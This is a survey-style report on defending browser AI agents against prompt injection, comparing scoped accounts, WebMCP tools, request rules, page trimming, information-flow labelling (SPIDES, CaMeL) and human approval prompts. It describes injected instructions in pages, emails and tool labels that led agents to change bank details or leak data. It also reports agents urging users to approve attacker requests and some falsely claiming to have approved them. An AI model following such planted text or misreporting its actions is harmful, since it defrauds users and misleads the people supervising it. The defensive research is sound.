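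With the check in place, the agents still submitted the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, and the server rejected every one. Some agents retried after a rejection, bringing the total to 103 requests. All 73 control runs in which the user's task named the action succeeded. When the task named the archive account and the page requested the other one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all 5 runs, and the server stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in 8 runs.

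Every attack task had an empty envelope and the test site offered no other route to the action, so the server was bound to reject any request an agent sent. The 70 rejections are therefore less informative than the findings that the agents attempted the action every time and that the check obstructed none of the authorised runs.

An attacker can still influence the user through the agent after the server rejects a request. In 49 of the 53 access attacks that the server blocked, the agent told the user in its final message to approve the request. In two others, it said it had approved the request. A user who followed the agent's advice would complete the attack, so Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user.

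Few companies could deploy the envelope today outside their own applications. The website needs a way to identify agent sessions, and it must receive the envelope through a channel that page content can't reach. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agent and the website, but a supplier has no reason to accept a customer's envelope on its portal. The extraction program also recognised only two forms of task. A version that handled ordinary requests would make mistakes, either blocking actions the user wanted or permitting ones the user didn't want.

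In the invoice task, an envelope would protect suppliers' bank details well. The task doesn't involve changing them, so the accounting application would reject any change the agent submitted. The envelope would not protect the totals, because nobody knows them until the agent has read the invoices.

### Limited accounts and scoped tokens

Many business applications already let an administrator create users with limited roles. The company could create a separate user for the agent that can enter draft bills but can't edit suppliers, approve payments or open payroll. The application's server enforces the role, so these limits hold even if the model is misled or finds a button for a forbidden action. With a separate account, the application's records can also show which actions were the agent's.

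A read-only login suits sites where the agent only collects information. On a supplier's portal, it would let the agent download invoices but not post messages or change the company's contact details. The login wouldn't keep the information private, since the agent could still send what it read to another site.

The closest test of this approach used agents that call named functions instead of operating a browser. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested agents on simulated banking and workplace chat tasks. The agents ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which refused any function the user's task did not need. With these limits, 7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 48% when the agent could call every function. The agents completed 58% of ordinary tasks with the limits and 68% without them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

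These figures probably overstate the benefit of limited accounts. Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution, whereas an administrator has to choose a role that covers every task the agent might receive. The study also used an old model, GPT-4o mini, which is easier to mislead than current models.

Every attack that got through used only functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to pay a bill but sent money to the attacker, which it could do because the permission didn't specify a recipient. Roles in web applications often have the same weakness, so an agent allowed to enter bills could enter a false one.

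If the accounting application has an API, a token can grant less access than a role. OAuth, the standard most services use to let a program into a user's account, divides access into named scopes, such as reading invoices or creating bills. A broker could issue a token for one scope and one task. Hossen cites a study that submitted the same action with broad and task-specific credentials and found that whether it went through depended on the scope. But the company can only choose from the scopes the service offers. If one scope covers both bills and supplier records, a token with that scope won't protect the bank details.

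### Tools that a website offers to agents

A website can also offer named tools, so an agent doesn't have to search the page for the right button. Google Chrome (2026) describes WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page register tools with defined inputs. The accounting application could register a tool that creates a draft bill from a supplier, an invoice number and a total. A harness could then permit or refuse that tool by name.

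WebMCP alone does not reduce an agent's power. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) notes that an agent can still use the site's other controls. The tools a site exposes through WebMCP can use the user's signed-in state, but they can't bypass the site's own permission checks. To limit the agent, the harness would have to turn off ordinary clicking and typing on that site and permit only the tools the task needs.

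Sites can label a tool as read-only, as having serious consequences, or as returning text from outsiders, according to Google Chrome's guidance for site developers. But in its separate guidance for agent developers, Chrome warns that a tool's name or description may hide instructions, and that a tool on an honest site may return hostile text from a user's comment. It advises developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly shows that it is read-only.

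That exception is risky because a read-only label is only a claim by the code that registered the tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested pages that contained a hostile script and found that a false read-only label was enough to draw agents to a hostile tool in 87% of runs on average. A harness should therefore not relax its checks because of the label.

WebMCP is still experimental. Sites can try it with Chrome from version 149 and Edge from version 159. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports it. A company can use WebMCP only on sites that have registered tools, which its suppliers' portals may not have done.

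### Rules for web requests

CELLMATE checks the requests the browser sends to a website. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, a particular request always adds an access key to the user's account, whichever button or page led to it.

The system needs a list of a site's important requests and what each one does. Meng and colleagues call this list an agent sitemap and expect websites to publish it. The website, a company's administrator or another trusted party then writes rules that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a $50 limit per purchase. A counter can limit how often the agent uses a permission. Without one, the agent could get around the price limit by placing two orders for $49.

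When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of rules that would let the agent complete it. This model receives only the task and the rule descriptions, so text on a page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then checks every request and blocks any the rules don't allow.

Three models chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of the tasks in each of three categories. Some errors gave the agent too much power and others too little. One model, asked to add a sofa to a wishlist, chose a permission for the shopping cart.

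Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's blocking with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. The user's task was to comment on an issue, and the attacks included deleting a project and stealing access tokens. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on the length of the site's list.

All 12 attacks required actions that the rules prohibited, so the test shows that the blocking works but not that it covers every kind of harm. An agent with permission to comment could still put private information in a comment, because CELLMATE doesn't check where the text came from. CELLMATE also doesn't cover WebSocket traffic, which many sites use for live updates. The largest obstacle is the sitemap. Meng and colleagues wrote the one for GitLab themselves, with 51 actions, and someone would have to write one for each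 supplier's portal and update it whenever the portal changed.

### Trimming the page to the task

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a defence that sits between the browser and the agent and needs no help from the website. It removes parts of the page that the task doesn't require and disables controls that the agent shouldn't use.

For each button, link and field, a model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model receives only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it. When it evaluates the change-password button, for example, its input doesn't include a review that an attacker has written elsewhere on the page.

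Prismata also has to identify which text outsiders wrote. It reads the page's structure from the outermost part inwards and looks for signs such as a heading that says "Reviews". When it finds one, it labels everything in that section as outside content before reading any of it, and nothing inside can later regain a higher level of trust. Another model, which is given only the user's task, determines whether the agent needs this kind of content at all. If so, the agent may read the content but can't click or type in it. Ordinary code enforces these decisions each time the agent proposes an action.

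The design assumes that text from outsiders rarely encloses the controls an agent might use. Villa and Tan checked this on 5,664 pages, using language models to label who wrote what. Of about 90,000 pieces of outside content, 1.2% enclosed a usable control. In most of those cases, an earlier heading or label showed that the content came from an outsider, which left about 0.1% where an attacker's text could influence the decision about a control.

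In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent completed 26.6% of ordinary tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. The drop is small, but the agent completed few tasks even without Prismata, and a more capable one might lose more. In a 20-task comparison, the cost of running the models rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and their total running time was about 2.5 times as long, although some requests ran in parallel.

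Prismata works on text and doesn't protect an agent that reads screenshots. The models that label page elements rarely allowed one that a human expert would have excluded, but Villa and Tan acknowledge that even with a high average, the models could still mislabel one critical button.

### What each limit would stop in the invoice task

The limits differ in whose cooperation they need and which of the bookkeeper's risks they address. The entries below are inferred from how each limit works, not from tests.

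| Limit | Who must cooperate | Changing a supplier's bank details | Posting accounting data in a portal's message field | Entering a false total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited role or scoped token in the accounting application | The application's provider | Stops it | Reduces the data available to post | Does not stop it |
| Read-only login on the portals | Each supplier | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
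| WebMCP tools only | Each site, and the harness developer | Stops it if the harness permits no such tool | Stops it if the harness permits no such tool | Does not stop it |
| Authority envelope | Each site that checks one | Stops it | Stops it only if the portal checks one too | Does not stop it |
| CELLMATE | Whoever lists each site's requests | Stops it | Stops it if the list covers the portal | Can cap the amount |
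| Prismata | The agent's developer | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Does not stop one in the invoice itself |

The limited role is the best place to start because it works with any agent and the company may be able to set it up the same day. None of these limits reliably catches a false total, because the agent's job is to enter totals.

### Denying one leg of the lethal trifecta

A developer can use Willison's trifecta as a design rule by removing the agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content or its means of sending data out. Alhindi describes a broader version from Meta, called the Rule of Two, in which the third element also includes the ability to change anything. The Rule of Two suits the invoice task better because it covers changes to a supplier's bank details.

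Alhindi applied the Rule of Two to a team of five agents that paid a small firm's suppliers. Only one agent could read email, and it had no access to the firm's records or bank. Each agent satisfied the rule on its own, but the agents passed text to one another. Alhindi planted an email containing a genuine invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7 of those.

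The firm needed only the supplier, invoice number, order number and total from each email. Alhindi therefore replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted those fields and discarded the rest. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. The team could still see private data and make payments, but its models no longer read text written by strangers.

If the portals provide invoices in a fixed format, the bookkeeper could add such a program to the split version of the invoice task described earlier. The program, not the agent that reads the portal, would then extract the numbers from the downloaded files.

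The rule doesn't work when the job depends on the untrusted text itself. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer customers' questions from a signed-in support mailbox. The agent has to read messages from strangers, look up their orders and send replies. A program can't reduce the messages to a few fields, because the agent needs to understand what each customer is asking. If the agent couldn't see orders, it could give only general answers, and if it couldn't send email, a person would have to send every reply.

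## Can private and untrusted content be kept apart inside the agent?

Private and untrusted content can be kept apart if the harness can identify which parts of a page are private and which parts strangers wrote. It can then hide those parts from the model that chooses the agent's actions, and check what has influenced an action before carrying it out. One design of this kind stopped every attack in a demanding test. But the design needs accurate labels on the pages the agent uses, and websites don't yet supply them.

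### From two models to labelled data

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model handles the user's request and can use tools, but untrusted text goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller stores this text in variables and passes only their names to the privileged model. For example, the privileged model can have an email summarised without reading the email or the summary. It directs the controller to fetch the email as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise VAR1, and show the user the result, VAR2.

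This protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would then send the document there without ever reading the attack. Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and anything derived from that value inherits the tags. The software can therefore trace the address to the notes and ask the user before sending anything there.

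Computer scientists call this information-flow control. Software labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, then blocks actions that would violate those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this method to an agent that plans one step at a time. FIDES hides a result from the planning model only if seeing it would restrict what the agent could do next.

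CaMeL and FIDES were designed for tools with a known purpose, such as sending an email, but a browser's click command has no single purpose. One workaround is to write the program before the agent opens a page. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system called Baya that does this. Its programs call trusted functions that somebody has to build and maintain for each website the agent uses.

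### How SPIDES labels a page

SPIDES adapts FIDES's approach to ordinary web pages. Zverev and colleagues give each piece of content a label (I, R), where I is its integrity, either Trusted or Untrusted, and R is the set of permitted readers, which can include the user and any web origins. Public content has no restriction on readers.

The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and those operators add labels to their pages' code. An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that encloses it, or (Trusted, Public) if there is none. On every other site, the harness labels everything (Untrusted, Public) and ignores any labels the operator has added.

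The agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen so far, has its own label, (I_ctx, R_ctx), which starts as (Trusted, Public). When the harness reveals untrusted content, the context becomes Untrusted. When it reveals private content, the context's readers shrink to R_ctx ∩ R, the readers permitted by both the context's label and the content's label. These changes last for the rest of the task.

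Before the model sees a page, the harness replaces some of the content with variables such as [var_2]. It hides a piece of content if

(I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R.

In words, the harness hides anything that would make the context less trusted or reduce its set of permitted readers.

The model can use hidden content in three ways. It can put a variable's name into an action, and the harness fills in the value. It can send the variable to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable. Or it can inspect the variable, which reveals the text to the model but makes the context's label more restrictive for the rest of the task.

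Two conditions then determine which actions the agent may take. The trusted-action condition holds if neither the context nor the action's input contains anything untrusted. The permitted-flow condition holds if the destination is permitted to read both the context and the input.

| Action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Reading the page or switching tabs | Nothing |
| Opening an address, clicking or submitting on a trusted site | Trusted action |
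| The same actions on any other site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Typing without submitting, or choosing an option, on any site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Running code in the page | Always blocked |

If an action fails its test, the harness asks the user to approve it. Because of the "or" in the table, SPIDES lets the agent send private data to any site while no untrusted text has influenced it, on the assumption that the user's task calls for it. The rules therefore stop an attacker from stealing data, but not an agent from sending it to the wrong place by mistake.

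### One page of the invoice task

Suppose a supplier shows the invoice total on a page of its own portal, and the bookkeeper's list of trusted sites includes both the portal and the accounting application. The page might carry these labels.

| Part of the page | Label | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and buttons | (Trusted, Public) | The text |
| Total of £1,240 | (Trusted, {user, portal, accounting application}) | [var_1] |
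| Stranger's message about delivery | (Untrusted, {user, portal}) | [var_2] |

The agent can enter the total without seeing it. It opens the accounting application and types [var_1] into the right field, and the harness inserts £1,240. The context and the total are both trusted, so the agent can enter the total and click "Save" without approval. If the stranger's message gives a false "corrected" total, the agent never reads it. None of the controls described so far reliably kept the agent from reading such a total.

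Now suppose the bookkeeper has also asked the agent to answer delivery queries, so it inspects [var_2]. The context becomes (Untrusted, {user, portal}). The agent can still type a reply on the portal, which is a permitted reader, but it needs approval to post the reply. It also needs approval for every other click on the portal and for opening the accounting application. It would need approval to type a total there too, because the context includes a message that the accounting application may not receive. The agent should therefore enter all the totals before it reads any messages, or handle the messages as a separate task.

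The example works only if the supplier runs the portal. If many suppliers share the portal, its operator can't vouch for the invoices they upload, so the total would deserve no more trust than the message.

### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a network of 28 linked sites that includes a shop, a social network and a search engine. They used the same network, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks for both SPIDES and SOPGuard, the origin-based defence described earlier. The researchers themselves labelled the page elements. Half of the attacks aim to steal data and half to cause unwanted actions. The attacks come from hostile websites, visitors' posts and third-party frames.

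The test did not rely on the models' resistance to injection. In 50 of the attacks, the researchers replaced the main model's output with the attacker's chosen actions as soon as hostile instructions reached the model. The other six attacks planted false data that the agent needed for its task, and in those the researchers left the models' output unchanged.

No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models. Without a defence, between 57.5% and 95.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The success rates were 53.2–73.2% against SOPGuard and 4.6–6.8% against untrusted content masking, a related design that hides strangers' text.

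SPIDES can stop a leak within a single site. In one attack, a direct message on the social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs because the data never left the site. SPIDES would let the agent type the address, since the site already holds it, but once the agent has read the message, a click on "Save changes" fails the trusted-action test. With SPIDES, the address stayed private in all 25 runs.

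SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. The table combines the published results for the benchmark's two kinds of task.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES | SOPGuard | Content masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
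| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 56.1% |

Three of the models scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower with SPIDES than with no defence. Opus 5.5 scored higher with SPIDES, partly because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some tasks when the model saw login details or phishing messages, which SPIDES hid from the main model. With SPIDES, model calls cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as with no defence.

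These completion rates assume a user who approves every request during ordinary tasks. To see how much the agents depended on this, the researchers counted the tasks each agent completed with no more than a given number of approvals. The measure comes from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which argues that earlier tests were unfair to information-flow control. Those tests gave agents that used it no approvals and compared them with undefended agents that could act as if a person had approved everything.

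Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with other defences after adding approvals to the others until all gave the same protection. With up to eight approvals allowed per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or content masking on every model. In their normal settings, SPIDES needed 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard only 0.22, but SOPGuard requests approval for fewer dangers.

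The attack results also depend on an ideal user who refuses every request an attacker has influenced. A real bookkeeper who approved one of those requests would let the attack through. In one variant, the researchers changed content masking so that its quarantined model could return free text as a hidden variable. This variant never asked for approval, so it avoids depending on the user's judgment. It also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model.

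### Masking untrusted content

Untrusted content masking is simpler than SPIDES because it labels only who wrote the content, not who may read it. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the website's owner marks the regions that outsiders can fill, and software replaces each region with a placeholder before the page reaches the agent. If the agent needs something from a hidden region, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, which can be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An answer in one of these forms cannot contain an instruction such as "open this address".

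The researchers tried it on ten websites they had built, with ten tasks on each, and three agents completed about as many tasks as before. The typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. On GitLab, the agents completed most of their tasks but couldn't answer questions that needed free text, such as what feature a user had requested. Letting the quarantined model return text, with the user's approval each time, restored the lost performance.

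In a separate test on GitLab with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, no injected instruction got through masking, while about 17% of the attacks succeeded without a defence.

The restricted answers can still be false. If the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project and the project names are hidden, the agent might ask the quarantined model about each one, "Is this the right project?" A hostile name could make the model answer yes, and the agent would invite the colleague to the attacker's project. Attacks like this, which supply false data and no instructions, account for all of masking's failures in MicroNet. In the invoice task, masking would hide the message, but the agent could still ask the quarantined model for the latest total in it and enter the attacker's figure. SPIDES handles this better because it keeps a revealed answer labelled as untrusted.

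### Using what the browser already knows

Iqbal objects that a site's owner can't label everything in advance, because other companies' scripts create and change parts of the page after it loads. Iqbal's INTACT system, proposed in October 2026, needs no labels from the owner. It records which script created or changed each element, and works out from the page's code what each element can do. For example, a link can open an address, but a paragraph can't.

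INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of the steps chosen so far. The model sees that element's code but no other element's text, and decides whether to click, type, select or do nothing. A hostile paragraph can therefore influence only the decision about that paragraph, and the harness won't click a paragraph. If another company's script created or changed the element, the harness also asks the user before acting on it.

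Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to follow any instruction it found. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. INTACT's planner proposed a step involving the attacker's content in 12.8% of cases, and each of those steps would at most have led to a request for the user's consent. Most of these steps involved a plausible "Continue" button that the attacker had added. On ordinary tasks, INTACT would have asked for consent on only 112 of the 1,091 pages.

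Isolation lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks, as judged by a model. That figure comes from comparing plans for a single page, and the agents never carried out the plans. Isolation also slowed planning to a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds.

In its present form, INTACT doesn't suit the invoice task. The model that fills in a field in the accounting application never receives text from elsewhere, so it couldn't copy a total from the portal. INTACT also trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. A stranger's message that the portal stores and displays would count as the supplier's content, and if it contained a link, the agent could click it without asking.

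### What the guarantees assume

The zero in the MicroNet results follows from SPIDES's design, as long as the design's assumptions hold. The test shows that SPIDES enforces its rules correctly when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often real labels would be right.

SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so it fails open if the site's operator forgets a label. Operators are most likely to miss content that other companies' scripts write into their pages. On 86% of the pages in Iqbal's crawl, the browser attributed at least one third-party element to the site itself. Records of which script wrote what could fill some of these gaps, and Iqbal suggests using them to support other defences.

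When Nikolić and colleagues wrongly labeled the region containing the attack as trusted, the attack's success rate against masking rose from 0% to about 6%. The test was small, and the agent's instructions still warned it about hostile content. An attacker who controlled the model's output, as in MicroNet, would succeed more often.

Software can infer some labels. Nikolić and colleagues removed the text from pages on three sites and had a model use the remaining structure to identify regions where outsiders could write. The model missed no types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 6.9% on Booking.com and about 10.5% on GitLab. Prismata, the page-trimming defence by Villa and colleagues, also infers authorship from page structure. Neither method determines who may read each item, which SPIDES needs in order to protect private data.

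SPIDES also labels readers by website, so it can't distinguish between the supplier's accounts department and another customer if both use the same portal. And it assumes that typing into a form has no effect until the agent submits the form. On a page that saves or sends text as it is typed, data could leak before the harness checks a click.

SPIDES relies on the list of trusted sites including every site where the user has an account. If the bookkeeper forgot to list the second supplier's portal, SPIDES would treat the portal's private data as public and could let a hijacked agent click buttons there without approval. The list also has to exclude dishonest sites, because their operators could label hostile text as trusted. An attacker who ran a script on an honest site could change the labels as well.

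Even with perfect labels, this kind of tracking covers only data that the agent passes along directly. Costa and colleagues note that an observer could still learn something from the agent's choice of actions or their timing. If an agent opened one page for large invoices and another for small ones, the site's operator could tell whether an invoice was large or small without receiving the figure.

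SPIDES also works only with agents that read a text outline of the page, not screenshots, because its labels apply to pieces of text. The same principle can work for screenshot-based agents if the software hides content before capturing the page. Nikolić and colleagues' agents, for example, used screenshots of masked pages.

Without labels, the planner has to write its plan without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one model that wrote a complete plan in advance and a second that looked at screenshots as the plan ran and reported what it found. The plans had to cover every likely situation, so they averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for simpler tools. The agents kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

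An attacker couldn't add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

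## When should a person have to approve an action?

A person should have to approve an action when a mistake would be hard to undo and a fixed rule can't determine in advance whether the action is right. If a task never needs an action, the harness should block that action without asking the user. If an action is easy to reverse, asking for approval mostly trains the user to click "Allow". Even when approval is appropriate, it is a weak control, because people in recent studies approved many of the harmful actions they saw.

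### What an approval can catch

Approval works best when the person can see the error in the action itself. For example, a bookkeeper can reject an agent's attempt to change a supplier's bank details when nobody requested the change. Approvals can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker, such as ordering the same item twice.

Approval prompts are much less useful when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the prompt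 also shows where the file's contents came from.

A request to enter a false total in the invoice task would look normal for the same reason. Approval can also come too late, because an agent sends private data out as soon as it opens a web address containing that data.

### What makes Chrome stop

Chrome's auto browse feature shows the user a plan before it starts. At that point, hostile text has had little chance to influence the plan, but the plan can't include details the agent hasn't found yet. During the task, three kinds of event should make Chrome ask the user.

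| Event | What decides | Deterministic? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to open a sensitive site, such as a bank's | A fixed list of sites | Yes | Sensitive sites missing from the list |
| Chrome is about to sign in with a saved password | Chrome, which controls access to the password manager | Apparently | Sites where the user is already signed in or has given lasting permission |
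| The agent is about to take a consequential step, such as paying or sending a message | A model's judgement | No | Steps the model wrongly considers routine |

The third trigger covers the most harmful actions and is the least certain. Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" before such steps. Google's help page says Gemini "may ask" the user to take over for payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before sending communications, changing the user's data or submitting web forms. The page also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and says monitoring the task is the most important protection.

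A company should plan around the help page's wording, which is more cautious than Berschadski's claim that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. In the invoice task, saving a total both submits a form and changes data, so Chrome might ask for approval on every invoice, or its model might classify the step as routine. The company can find out by running the task on a test account.

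### How two other products decide

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, the user approves the plan described earlier, and Claude asks again before using another site, downloading a file or entering sensitive information. In automatic mode, Anthropic's action classifier checks actions instead, but if it keeps blocking them, Claude goes back to asking the user about each step. The third mode skips both the user's approval and the classifier's checks.

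Even on a site the user has chosen to "always allow", Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. The guide prohibits purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions. It does not explain how Claude recognises these actions, and deciding whether information is sensitive probably requires a model's judgement. The guide also says the third mode never pauses, yet it lists actions that need permission in every mode, so nobody should rely on those protections in that mode without testing them.

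Claude in Chrome now automatically approves actions it considers safe unless the user switches this off, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for confirmation before a booking, a payment or another step that is hard to reverse, even on a website that has been allowed. It says ChatGPT's desktop browser also asks before using a new website, unless the user has already allowed that host or chosen a looser setting. Ordinary code can check a host against a list, but recognising a binding commitment on an unfamiliar page takes judgement.

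### Who decides when to ask

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. If the agent decides, an attacker who has misled it about the task can also get it to skip asking for approval. The note in Hossen's test worked this way, by presenting an access request as a pending step in the user's work.

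Chrome only partly follows the rule. Google chose the categories that need confirmation, but a model decides whether a click belongs to one of them. Parker compares this judgement to Chrome's other safety classifiers, which suggests that a model separate from the agent's makes it. If so, an attacker would have to mislead both models, which is harder but still possible.

Operators who want more reliable triggers can require approval for events that ordinary code recognises, such as a file upload, a sign-in or the first time the agent types on a new site. A system like CELLMATE, which checks web requests, could hold any request that changes a supplier's bank details until a person approves it, whichever button produced the request. Some accounting applications can also require a second person to confirm such a change, which works even if the agent's own software never requests approval.

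The evidence on letting users set the rules themselves is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, with no attacker involved. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

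One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Group | Average prompts | Excess actions approved when prompted | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
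| Model referred some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they usually said yes. Yan can't explain why they approved more. The 67% covers only actions that their own rules had sent back to them, so it isn't directly comparable with the other groups' figures.

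An "ask" rule blocks an action only if somebody refuses it. In the test, every action that read private data went beyond what the user had requested. A "never" rule would have stopped all of these actions without affecting the task, yet only 10 of the 35 people in the third group chose one. Yan did not test rules written by an operator, who would at least know which powers a recurring job requires.

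### What the approval screen should show

A useful approval screen shows the exact action and enough context to judge it. In the invoice task, each item below could help the approver catch a different error.

| Item | Where the harness should get it | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The browser's record of the page's address | Typing into a supplier's portal instead of the accounting application |
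| Account | The signed-in account, checked outside the agent's summary | Entering bills in another company's books |
| Recipient | The actual field or request | A payment to an unfamiliar bank account |
| Amount | The value about to go in, beside the original invoice | A false total |
| Data leaving | The full text or file | Accounting figures in a message to a supplier |

A summary written by the agent is weak evidence because whatever misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. In Hossen's tests, agents usually advised the user to approve the attacker's request after the server had rejected it. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts on their approval screen from a recorder that the agent can't alter. They also recommend checking again if the details change after the user has reviewed them, since approval of one payment should not carry over to another. The approval prompt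 also has to appear outside the web page, because an agent can press a consent button on the page.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the content of the screen matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four screen designs and gave each person 12 requests to approve or refuse, half of them harmful.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
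|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from linking those facts was uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval that included zero. When harmful requests depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether or not the facts were linked.

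Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They might do worse at work, where harmful requests are rare and unexpected. The better screens also roughly doubled the time per decision, which is reasonable for a payment but not for every click.

Browser agents would have trouble producing the fourth screen, because the harness needs a record of how earlier steps led to the current one. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records, but only 64% when some records were missing. A browser harness often has no access to what a website's server has done, so its records will usually have gaps.

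In practice, many prompts show far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt might show a command that runs a script but not what the script does. A browser prompt that asks only whether the agent may click "Continue" has the same problem.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

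Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. The best measurements of it come from coding agents, and there is little direct evidence from people supervising browser agents in their own accounts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

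Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review would have added little, because testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the check allowed.

The study probably makes people look more careless than they would be with their own money, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why automatic checks were becoming the default. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at random times, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that routine prompts are unlikely to work as a main defence, even allowing for these objections.

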